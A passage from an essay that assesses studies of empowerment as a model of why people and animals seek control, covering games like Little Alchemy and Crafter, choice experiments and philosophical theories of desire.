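Adults also respond to trivial effects. In *Motivation from Control*, Eitam, Kennedy and Higgins (2013) had participants press keys in response to shapes. People responded faster when each press produced a brief visual effect, even though it was always the same and earned them nothing. Further experiments indicated that the benefit did not come from feedback about performance, and that the effect helped only when people could be confident they had caused it. Delaying the effect removed the benefit. Karsh and Eitam reported in 2015 that people who could choose among several keys favoured those more likely to produce an effect.

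The keys that people favoured gave them both more flashes and more control over flashes, so a liking for flashes would explain the preference. The effect of delay is better evidence that control matters, because a late flash is as bright as a prompt one. However, empowerment does not explain this effect. A flash that always follows a press by half a second depends on the press as completely as an immediate one, so both give the person 1 bit of empowerment. People may be responding to how soon an effect follows their act, which is usually a sign of control, rather than to how much control they have. An experimenter could separate the flashes from control over them by adding a key that has no effect while the screen flashes just as often by itself.

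### Elements that lead to more elements

Richer settings give people more to control as they explore. In the online game Little Alchemy 2, a player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines elements two at a time. Fire and earth make lava, for example, and every new element stays available for later combinations. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs, about one in 75, produce anything. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29,493 players, who made nearly 4.7 million attempts. The average player, who was not paid, tried 158 combinations and found 51 elements.

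Brändle and colleagues define an element's empowerment as the number of distinct elements it can lead to in combination with others. "Human" leads to 83 and "alien" to one, a UFO. Making a human from life and clay is therefore more empowering than making an alien from life and space. This measure counts elements instead of calculating mutual information. If each result is a separate outcome that the player can produce at will, the values in bits are log₂ 83, or about 6.4, for "human" and log₂ 1, or 0, for "alien".

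Players don't know the full list of combinations, so the researchers needed a model of what players would guess. They trained neural networks on the meanings of the elements' names and on part of the list. For pairs outside that part, the networks estimated the probability that the pair would work, P(success), and the probability of each possible result e. The value of a pair was

P(success) × Σ P(e) n(e),

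where n(e) is the number of elements that e leads to. The main rival model assumed that players try what they have used least. It gives an element the value √(log T / (t + 1)), where T is the number of attempts so far and t is the number of times the player has used that element.

For each attempt, Brändle and colleagues randomly picked another pair of elements that the player could have tried, and used a regression to find which measures best distinguished the chosen pair from the random one. The combination of empowerment and uncertainty did this best, with coefficients of 0.38 and 0.22. Players also tended to reuse recent elements, but the coefficient for empowerment was 0.40 after controlling for this. Players were more likely to use a new element immediately if it led to many others, and more likely to keep playing after finding such elements.

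A pair that produces nothing can't be empowering, so a player who cared only about making something new would also appear to seek empowerment. To check this, the researchers compared successful attempts only with other pairs that would have succeeded, and failures only with pairs that would have failed. Empowerment still predicted players' choices, though with a coefficient of only 0.08, so players were not just looking for the next success.

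But a player who wants a large collection also has good reason to prefer "human" to "alien". Suppose she is certain that one pair of elements makes an alien and thinks another has a 60% chance of making a human. With one attempt left, trying for the alien adds one element to her collection, and trying for the human adds 0.6 on average. With ten attempts left, the alien and the UFO it can make add at most two elements. If half of her later attempts with the human would succeed, trying for the human adds 0.6 × (1 + 9 × 0.5), or 3.3, elements on average. A player who looks ahead should therefore make the choice the empowerment model predicts, even if she has no interest in control. Brändle and colleagues tested a model of players who want the next attempt to succeed, but not one of players who want as many elements as possible by the end.

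In a follow-up, Brändle and colleagues paid 97 people to discover elements in Tiny Alchemy, a smaller version of the game. The coefficient for empowerment was 0.30, and they note that these players behaved similarly to the unpaid ones, so the model also describes people with an ordinary reason to collect elements. Another 98 people played Tiny Pixels, which has the same structure but scrambled pictures and meaningless names. There the coefficient was −0.05, so players were no longer drawn to useful elements. This shows that people use what they know about the world to guess which elements are useful, but a collector would need that knowledge just as much as someone who wanted empowerment.

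### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

Crafter is a game like Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools, find food and fight off attackers. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, let 24 adults and 26 children aged eight or over play it for up to 20 minutes. They told the players what each button did but gave them no goal or score. They also trained artificial agents for a million steps each, rewarding some for visiting varied states, others for finding novel ones, and others for in-game achievements and staying healthy.

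Lidayan and colleagues then calculated how varied each player's experiences were (entropy), how new they were (information gain), and how much the player's actions determined what happened next (empowerment). Players with higher entropy and empowerment tended to unlock more of the game's achievements, such as making a tool for the first time. Information gain was not related to achievement in the same way, perhaps because players can gain a lot of information by trying actions that do nothing. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily throughout play. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may guide exploration early on, and that control may guide it later.

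The link between empowerment and progress comes partly from how the researchers measured both. They added up empowerment over every situation the player had met, and treated the result of any untried action as completely unpredictable. A player who has learned to exert 1 bit of control in each of 20 situations scores 20 bits, while one who has done so in 10 situations scores 10. The total therefore grows as a player discovers what her actions do, whatever her reason for trying them. Achievements in Crafter mark the meaningful changes a player can bring about, so the two measures largely record the same discoveries.

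Entropy and empowerment are also hard to separate in a game like Crafter. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) explains that empowerment measures both how far actions determine outcomes and how varied those outcomes can be. When the result of every action is certain, only the variety matters, and empowerment equals the greatest entropy over next states that the player could produce. Crafter has some chance events, but most of a player's own actions have predictable results.

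Goals may matter more than either. Children who more often voiced a goal while talking to themselves during play, such as needing meat, unlocked more achievements per game (a correlation of 0.8). This analysis included only ten children, and Lidayan and colleagues call it preliminary. But if children were mostly pursuing their own goals, they would have gained control along the way without seeking it for its own sake.

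### Machines that make stars

Yiu and colleagues tried to separate control from variety. They told 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults a story about an elf who needed help making stars. Participants watched a narrator put stars into the small, medium and large slots of three machines. One machine always produced the same size of star, whichever slot the narrator used. In another, the size of the star matched the size of the slot. In the third, the sizes were random.

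The machine with only one result is predictable but gives no control over the size of the star, because it produces the same result whichever slot a person chooses, although Yiu and colleagues call it "purely controllable". The matching machine gives a person log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits of empowerment over the star's size, and the other two machines give 0.

Most tests asked participants to make a specific thing. When asked for an extra small star, 46% of children and 81% of adults picked the right slot on the matching machine, while Yiu and colleagues expected 33% by chance. Children and adults also applied what they had learned to hats of different sizes and bulbs of different brightness. In a second study, 66 children and 60 adults used two machines, one that controlled size but not brightness and one that did the reverse. When asked which machine they would keep to make bigger things, 73% of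 the children and 80% of the adults picked the one that controlled size. These answers show that people recognise control and use it when they have a goal.

In the first study, Yiu and colleagues asked participants which of the three machines they would keep for making new things at work, and which they would keep to play with. The question about play comes closer to measuring whether people value control for its own sake. For work, 49% of children and 75% of adults chose the matching machine. For play, 59% of adults but only 31% of children chose it, and the children's choices were spread evenly across the machines. Both groups chose the random machine more often for play than for work.

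The children's answers are evidence against a strong desire for control, at least in this setting. They may still have had a mild one, because the 95% interval for the share who kept the matching machine runs from about 22% to 42%. The adults clearly preferred the matching machine even for play, which is some of the better evidence in this section that people like control. But they had just spent the session making stars, hats and bulbs on request, so they may have imagined playing by making things. An experimenter could test this by asking adults about play before giving them any tasks.

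### Curiosity, competence and control over one's own ideas

Psychologists often contrast curiosity, the wish to know, with competence, the wish to be able to do things. Dai and Gopnik compared the two in *Understand Intrinsic Motivation in Causal Learning Through Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2025). In one experiment, 40 adults had up to ten minutes to combine objects in a magic pot and discover the rule for which combinations worked. Empowerment, a measure of control, predicted their choices better than information gain, a measure of learning. Of the three measures tested, only empowerment predicted how well they later answered questions about the rule. The evidence for this last result is fragile, because adding all three measures to the model did not improve its fit significantly (p = 0.084).

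In the other experiment, 40 adults tried to discover which features of an object set off a detector. Empowerment and information gain both predicted what they tried and how accurately they identified the features. The detector went off 80% of the time for an object with all the right features and 20% of the time otherwise. Someone who knows the rule can choose between these probabilities, which gives them 1 − H(0.2), or 0.28 bits, of control over the detector. Learning how it works therefore brought both knowledge and control. Participants were also told to find the rule and could earn a bonus, and Dai and Gopnik acknowledge that these incentives may have overlapped with any intrinsic motive.

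Researchers can isolate each motive in artificial agents. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, simulated agents in a world of floor squares, walls, deadly lava and slippery ice. An agent that sought only information discovered the most squares but often died because it kept returning to the unpredictable ice and sliding into the lava. An agent that sought only empowerment stayed where it started and never died. An agent that sought the sum of the two explored most of the world and had a better ratio of discoveries to deaths.

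People do not behave like the agent that stayed at home, so their exploration cannot be driven only by a desire for the empowerment they already have. Yiu and colleagues describe seeking a gain in empowerment, which would give an explorer reason to leave a place she has already mastered. Brändle and colleagues' measure concerns what a new element will make possible, while the agent that stayed at home looked only one step ahead and valued the control available where it stood. Behavior that fits one version of the idea is therefore not evidence for the other.

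Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, proposed that the control may be internal. They define "representational empowerment" as an agent's ability to maintain and diversify its own knowledge in a controlled way. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing*, define it as a form of empowerment in which the actions are edits to the agent's model of the world, such as adding or refining a concept, and the outcomes are the resulting models. For example, a cook who can sort food only into raw and done can think about it in more ways after learning to distinguish rare from medium.

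Dai and colleagues tested the idea on 70 people who experimented with flasks that had a temperature, a colour and a weight. At each step, they chose which flask and property to change and how finely to observe the results. Finer readings distinguished more values but were noisier. Participants chose the medium level of detail 43% of the time, the fine level 38% and the coarse level 19%, and the medium level's share rose from 35% to 46% over four tasks. Representational empowerment best predicted how much detail they chose, while ordinary empowerment best predicted which flask and property they changed.

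Dai and colleagues compared models of the flasks by the goals each let a person reach, so two models that allowed the same goals counted as one outcome. If each of the three levels of detail led to a different set of goals, a participant choosing among them would have log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits of representational empowerment. If the fine and medium levels led to the same set, she would have 1 bit. Participants had to reach such goals at the end of each task, so someone who wanted only to succeed would also have favoured a helpful level of detail. People who used the medium level more did reach more goals, but the correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the differences between them, and Dai and colleagues describe it as an association, not a causal effect.

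### What a good fit can show

*Scaling Empowered Agents* calls empowerment "a motivation thought to explain human behavior" and cites several of these studies. The studies support a weaker claim, that measures of empowerment help to predict what people do while exploring. How recently an element had been used also predicted what players of Little Alchemy did, but that doesn't show that they wanted to reuse elements for its own sake. A measure can predict behaviour because it tracks something else that people want or, in a game like this, because the screen keeps the last element in view.

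In Crafter, an agent that was rewarded for achievements and health, but not for empowerment, scored higher on empowerment than the children did. It gained control because control helped it unlock achievements. An observer who had only its record of play, and who took high empowerment as a sign of a desire for empowerment, would conclude that the agent had a stronger desire for it than any typical child.

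As with activity in the striatum, how strongly a good fit supports a motive depends on how often the fit would occur without that motive. Suppose a player who wants empowerment has a 90% chance of playing Little Alchemy as the model predicts, and a collector who plans ahead has an 80% chance. If the two kinds of player were equally likely beforehand, a good fit raises the probability that a player wants empowerment from 50% to only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why researchers can estimate a coefficient precisely from millions of attempts and still learn little about why people play.

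Experimenters could learn more from situations in which control is no longer useful. Suppose a player of Little Alchemy knows that she has one attempt left, and that one pair of elements will make a human and another an alien. Either choice adds one element to her collection, so if she only wants to collect elements, she should be indifferent between them, apart from any liking for humans or aliens. If she wants empowerment for itself, she should still make the human, the more empowering element, although she will never combine it with anything.

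## Whether the evidence shows a final desire for control

No experiment has yet given players of Little Alchemy that last turn, so the case for a final desire for control rests on many imperfect experiments. The argument has five premises:

1. People and animals take control, or pay for it, where it brings them nothing further.
2. They do not do this because choosing has paid in the past, or because they expect it to pay later.
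3. They want the control itself, and not something that comes with it, such as pleasure, information or freedom from interference.
4. To want something in this way is to have a final desire for it.
5. The control they want is what empowerment measures.

Anyone who accepts the first four premises should accept that people and animals have a final desire for control. Someone could accept those four but reject the fifth, that this desire is a desire for empowerment.

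The premise that people take control even when they gain nothing else by it is the best supported of the five. Munuera and colleagues found that subjects kept choosing when both branches always paid, and Freundt and colleagues' participants paid an average of 5% of a lottery's value to pick between lotteries they liked equally. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2013), a working paper by Bartling, Fehr and Herz, reports that a large majority of subjects valued decision rights beyond their practical benefit. Choosing did give people some control in these experiments, since it settled which picture or lottery they got. But the amounts were small, and about a quarter of Freundt's participants would pay not to choose, so the premise is true of many people but not everyone. The evidence for animals is weaker. Eight of the 11 pigeons in the 2026 experiment showed no lasting preference for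 a choice, and a kea that opens a lidded cup may just like opening lids.

### A lifetime in which choosing paid

Choosing may have a learned value, left over from a lifetime in which it usually paid, and an hour of equal pay would do little to remove that value. Suppose a person credits choosing with an advantage v. Each free choice in the laboratory brings no advantage, so it moves her estimate a small fraction α of the way to zero. After n free choices, the estimate is

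v(1 − α)ⁿ.

Munuera's subjects took the free square about 31 times in a test block of 48 trials. If α is 0.001, so that the estimate reflects roughly a subject's last thousand choices, it keeps 97% of its size after 31 free choices. If the log-odds of her choosing the free square are proportional to the estimate, her preference falls from 65% to 64.6%, which is too small a change for an experiment of this size to detect. The estimate would take nearly 700 free choices to fall by half. The steady preference that Munuera and colleagues found is therefore evidence only against a learned value that fades quickly.

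Subjects might also want to choose because they expect to benefit later. Liljeholm found that planning for changes in the tokens' value explained people's choice of rooms better than a preference for control did. Planning is a less plausible explanation when nothing is going to change. Munuera and colleagues told their subjects that the odds of reward would stay the same from training to test, and most still wanted to choose.

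### An extinction test

Psychologists test whether a behaviour depends on reward by stopping the reward and seeing whether the behaviour fades, which they call extinction. Adults are poor subjects for such a test of choice, because nobody knows how much they have gained from choosing during their lives. Experimenters could instead use young pigeons, whose whole history they could control. For one group, a branch with two keys would always give more food than a branch with one key, and for another group, the two branches would always give the same amount. Both groups would then get equal food from both branches for thousands of trials.

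If pigeons prefer choice only because of past food rewards, the birds that never gained by choosing should never develop the preference, and the preference of the others should fade to nothing. If pigeons also have an unlearned liking for choice, the birds that never gained by choosing should still prefer it, and the preference of the others should fall to the same level and stay there.

The test would also need a coloured light that had signalled extra food as often as the two-key branch had. Learned value can fade so slowly that it looks permanent, and the light would show how slowly it fades. If the birds lost interest in the light after 2,000 trials but still preferred two keys after 10,000, past food could not be the only reason for that preference.

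The test would have to be long, because animals persist longer in a habit that was rewarded only some of the time, as choosing is. It would also have to take place in more than one setting, because a pigeon might learn only that choosing is useless in the test box. A rat that has stopped pressing a lever in one cage often starts again in another.

No experiment described so far comes close to this design. Kim and colleagues' review found that changing reward history shifted preferences for choice, which suggests that learned value explains at least part of those preferences. The grey parrots' willingness to work for food did not decline over a month, but a parrot that likes foraging would behave the same way.

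Extinction could show where a preference came from, but not whether it was final. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory on which people acquire new final desires by association. An infant wants a full stomach and a dry bottom, and her mother's presence often comes just before both. The same learning that makes her seek food can then make her want her mother for no further reason. If adults came to want choice in this way, their desire for it is both learned and final, and the argument for a final desire doesn't need to exclude learned value. That premise matters only to the further claim that people and animals want control by nature.

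A better test of whether someone wants a thing as a means is whether she still wants it after learning that it no longer serves the end. A woman who carries an umbrella only to keep dry will leave it at home once she believes it won't rain. Munuera's subjects estimated the odds of free and forced pictures about equally well, and they knew those odds were fixed. Their preference for choosing didn't depend on a mistaken belief that it brought more reward, which is some evidence that they no longer wanted choice as a means, however they came to want it.

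### Evolved desires

Control helps animals survive, and so does escaping a burn, but that does not make the desire for either instrumental. An instrumental desire depends on another desire and on a belief that connects the two. A pigeon has no beliefs about how many descendants it will leave, so it can't want two keys as a means to having more descendants. People don't need such beliefs to want things either, since couples who use contraception want sex while preventing the pregnancies that explain why the desire evolved.

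Munuera and colleagues suggest that choice may have acquired intrinsic value because it was especially useful in the environments where learning evolved. Animals that sought choice could improve their control over their surroundings and find more food in the long run.

Control helps animals survive, but this is weak evidence that evolution produced a desire for control in particular. Animals that liked novelty, enjoyed moving about and hated restraint would have gained a good deal of control without wanting it. Natural selection could have worked through those simpler desires, with much the same benefits to survival.

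### Control or something that comes with it

Philosophers have their own reasons for thinking that people value choice for more than its results. Scanlon's *The Significance of Choice* (1988) starts from the idea that it is often good for a person if what happens depends on how they respond to a set of alternatives. This is control, not just the freedom to pick. Scanlon distinguishes three kinds of value that control can have, though he allows that they may overlap and that there may be others.

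Choice has instrumental value when a person's response to the alternatives is a good guide to what will satisfy him. Scanlon would like his dinner to match his tastes, and ordering it himself is usually the best way to ensure that. This value disappears if he is drunk or his friends know the cuisine better than he does.

Choice has demonstrative value when the outcome expresses something about the person. Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would choose better, because the present will then reflect his feelings and his thoughts about the occasion. Demonstrative value can also be negative. If a job must go to either his friend or a stranger, he might prefer somebody else to decide, so that the result need not reflect his judgement of their merits or how he weighs merit against loyalty.

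Choice has symbolic value where people normally decide for themselves unless they are incompetent, because not having the choice would imply that they had been judged incompetent. For example, Scanlon might order his own meal in an exotic restaurant, even if he ate worse as a result, to avoid publicly admitting his ignorance.

Equal pay in an experiment removes most of the instrumental value of choice, but not necessarily its demonstrative or symbolic value. A subject who remembers which picture always pays can demonstrate her memory, at least to herself. Demonstrative value explains Freundt and colleagues' result less well, because picking between lotteries one likes equally expresses no taste. Symbolic value might explain why their participants paid twice as much to keep the decision from a stranger as from a coin, since nobody takes a coin toss as a judgment of their competence. But any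 slight must have been mild, because the stranger knew nothing about the participant.

Scanlon takes his examples to show that people reasonably attach intrinsic significance to having outcomes depend on their choices. The examples are less clear evidence that people have a final desire for control. The husband wants his present to express his love, and choosing it is part of doing so. He may have no wish to choose a present for a colleague he barely knows. Choosing his wife's present is then an instance of showing love, just as not shouting at the drunk was an instance of civility. He wants to show love for its own sake, and that desire is broader than a desire for control.

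The desire to have done something oneself could also explain some preferences for choice. In *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship*, about 14% of subjects resisted help even when the person offering it could not see that they had. This share was significantly higher than the error rate, and the paper attributes it to a genuine preference for having authored the solution. It also cites a 2016 finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that people are unwilling to use algorithms that predict much better than they do unless they can influence the prediction slightly. Someone can satisfy a desire for authorship by contributing, even with very little control over the result.

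The evidence about interference is divided. Neri and Rommeswinkel, in *Decision Rights*, measured preferences for freedom, for power and against interference separately. They concluded that most participants valued decision rights because they disliked interference from others, not because they enjoyed freedom or power. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found that only self-reliance, not independence from others or power, was a significant motive among their subjects in France and Japan. A desire for self-reliance is much closer to a desire for control than a dislike of interference is, so the two studies conflict on this premise. In Freundt and colleagues' coin version, about half of the average price remained when no other person would decide, which suggests that both studies may be partly right.

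### The hedonist reply

Psychological hedonists hold that pleasure is the only thing anyone wants for its own sake. On their view, people want control because they enjoy it. This would explain why, in Shoval and colleagues' study, the participants who had most enjoyed choosing were the most likely to ask to choose again.

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, gave the classic answer to hedonism in sermons he published in 1726. He argued that much pleasure comes from getting what one wants, which requires wanting something other than pleasure. A hockey fan enjoys his team's victory because he wanted the team to win, while someone who doesn't care about hockey gets no joy from the same score. If people enjoy deciding for themselves in the same way, their enjoyment depends on a desire to decide and cannot replace that desire as an explanation.

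Some pleasures don't depend on a desire. A warm bath is pleasant even for someone who had no desire for one, and picking things on a screen may be pleasant in the same way. The bath also stays pleasant whatever the bather believes, whereas the fan's joy vanishes if he learns that the reported score was wrong. An experimenter could therefore let people choose and then tell half of them that the computer had ignored their choices. If they enjoy choosing because they want control, the news should spoil their enjoyment.

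The experimenter could also offer people a game with working buttons or a game with dummy buttons, and tell them that before playing they would forget which one they had picked. Someone who wants control itself should pay more for working buttons, while someone who wants only the pleasure of control should not.

Most of Shoval and colleagues' distracted participants asked to choose even though choosing did not increase their enjoyment, which is already some evidence against the hedonist view.

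The strength of the hedonist's explanation also depends on what pleasure is. According to the blog post *Pleasure and Desire*, most philosophers analyse pleasures as experiences that a person wants to have or to continue. If they are right, saying that people choose for pleasure means that they want the experience of choosing, and this desire is no more basic than a desire for control would be. The post instead argues that pleasures are feelings that carry information about what is good for the organism. If so, pleasure does not depend on desire, and the hedonist can still use pleasure to explain why people want to choose.

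### What each theory of desire implies

Wanting something finally means wanting it with no further goal in mind. The fourth premise is difficult because of the word "want". Experiments record actions, ratings and brain activity, and philosophers disagree about which of these matter to desire.

On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Munuera's subjects took the free square whichever side of the screen it was on, so on this theory they had at least a weak desire to choose. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) describes a well-known objection by the philosopher Warren Quinn, who imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. It seems wrong to say that he wants the radios on. Some subjects might also take the free square automatically,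 because they are used to choosing.

On the pleasure theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it does not. The hedonist's evidence that people enjoy control is then evidence that they desire it. If a woman enjoys the thought that what happens depends on her, she desires that it should, and her enjoyment is part of that desire rather than an alternative to it. But the theory also implies that Shoval's distracted participants had little desire to choose, although most of them asked to.

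Timothy Schroeder defended another theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). He thinks desire has three faces, action, pleasure and reward, and that only reward is essential. He and Nomy Arpaly developed the theory in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they hold that desiring something means that it is an object of the brain's reward system. This system predicts how much reward is coming and compares the prediction with what arrives, and the animal learns what to pursue from the difference. A reward, in the technical sense used here, is anything that drives this kind of learning.

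Pober accepts most of this theory but thinks that desire depends on the reward a creature's reward system predicts, rather than the reward it registers. He imagines Marge, who expects to hate frogs' legs, tries one to please her host, and loves it. If desire depended on what her reward system registers when she eats, she would seem to have wanted frogs' legs all along, whereas on Pober's view she began to want them only after she had tasted them.

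The theories disagree about two findings:

| Theory | What a desire to choose consists in | Distracted participants who asked to choose but enjoyed it no more | Striatal response to cues that promise a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Readiness to do what one thinks will secure a choice | They desired to choose | Relevant only if it leads to action |
| Pleasure | Readiness to enjoy having a choice | They had little desire to choose | Relevant only if it accompanies pleasure |
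| Reward (Arpaly and Schroeder) | Choosing counts as a reward when it happens | Unclear without a measure of learning | Indirect evidence, because the response precedes the choice |
| Expected reward (Pober) | The reward system predicts that choosing will be rewarding | Unclear without a measure of prediction | More direct evidence |

Under the reward theory, it matters a great deal which of two models of learning is correct. In Munuera and colleagues' model, choosing adds a fixed bonus, so choosing is itself a reward. In Cockburn and colleagues' model, choosing only makes good surprises count for more. If Cockburn's model is the full explanation, the reward theory gives no grounds for saying that people desire a choice, however often they choose to have one. Munuera and colleagues acknowledge that the two mechanisms produce similar behavior and that separating them would probably take specially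 designed tasks.

Their block with certain reward is slight evidence of a bonus for choosing itself, since the advantage that Cockburn's model gives to free choices should fade there. Suppose a learner starts from 0 and moves 20% of the way to the full value of 1 after each forced reward, but 30% of the way after each free one. After 12 rewards of each kind, she values the free picture at 0.99 and the forced one at 0.93. After 24, both are above 0.99, and the advantage is almost gone. A bonus would last, as the subjects' preference did. However, Cockburn's full model might preserve an early advantage for longer than this example does.

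The reward theory also has weaknesses. It allows a creature that can neither feel nor move to have desires, which many philosophers find hard to accept. Pober notes that scientists dispute whether the brain structures Schroeder identified really compute reward. A review of *Three Faces of Desire* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* says the book's major claims are often questionable.

Some preferences may also be too unstable to reveal any desire. In a 1971 experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people two bets with almost the same expected value. Subjects tended to choose one but were often willing to pay more for the other. Shoval's participants were also sensitive to how the question was asked, since only about half asked to choose when they could say that they did not mind. A strong final desire for control should not depend so much on how the question is asked, though a weak one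 might.

### Empowerment and what people seek

Even if people want control for its own sake, there are several reasons to think the control they want is not the kind that empowerment measures.

Empowerment depends on what a person could bring about, not on whether she is the one who decides. Suppose Scanlon's assistant picks a present for Scanlon's wife and leaves it on his desk, and Scanlon can exchange it for anything else in the shop. What his wife receives still depends entirely on what he does, so his empowerment over it is the same as if he had gone to the shop. But he has not chosen the present, which is what he wanted to do. Similarly, Liljeholm had to include a separate bonus for playing the machines oneself, which applies even to a room whose machines are identical and whose empowerment is 0. Dietvorst and colleagues' subjects, who wanted only a small effect on the algorithm's prediction,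 also seem to have cared more about taking part than about how much they controlled.

Empowerment counts unwanted outcomes as much as wanted ones. A woman with buttons for tea and coffee would gain 0.58 bits of empowerment from a third button that wipes out her savings, though most people would pay to be rid of it. Munuera's cautious subjects showed a milder form of this aversion. They had 1 bit of control over pictures in every block, but the free branch lost its appeal for them when one of its pictures never gave a reward. Hayes's pigeons likewise came to prefer a branch without the tempting small meal.

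Empowerment also doesn't depend on what the choice is about. Scanlon observes that in moral argument, people take it as given that they should be able to choose what they wear and whom they live with, but treat choosing what others wear, or how others live, as much less important. Some people regard even a brief seat-belt buzzer as a significant loss of freedom, while Scanlon thinks the loss is trivial. These differences depend on what a choice means to the person, which the formula does not include.

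Finally, new options can never reduce empowerment, because the measure takes the best pattern of action available and a person can always ignore a new option. Empowerment also has no upper limit, since each doubling of the number of distinct outcomes adds a bit. But people do not always want more options. In Freundt and colleagues' experiment, 27% would pay to give up a choice, and the average willingness to pay for a choice among Grüner and Rohde's participants was negative.

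Some of this reluctance is compatible with wanting empowerment, because choosing takes effort. Suppose a diner values each bit of control over her meal at 10p, and reading each item on the menu costs her 1p worth of effort. With n dishes, she gains

10 log₂ n − n

pence. This is greatest when n is 10/ln 2, or about 14, and a menu of 60 dishes is worth less than nothing to her. She wants control and still prefers a short menu.

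Effort doesn't explain the case of the friend and the stranger. Scanlon could make that decision in a second, but he wants to avoid it because he objects to the result depending on him. Empowerment cannot represent this objection to control itself, since its lowest possible value is 0.

A defender of empowerment could count only the outcomes that matter to a person, and give some of them negative weight. The measure would then fit people's behaviour better. But calculating it would require knowing what they want, so it could no longer be what Klyubin and colleagues proposed, a single goal for every animal or artificial agent.
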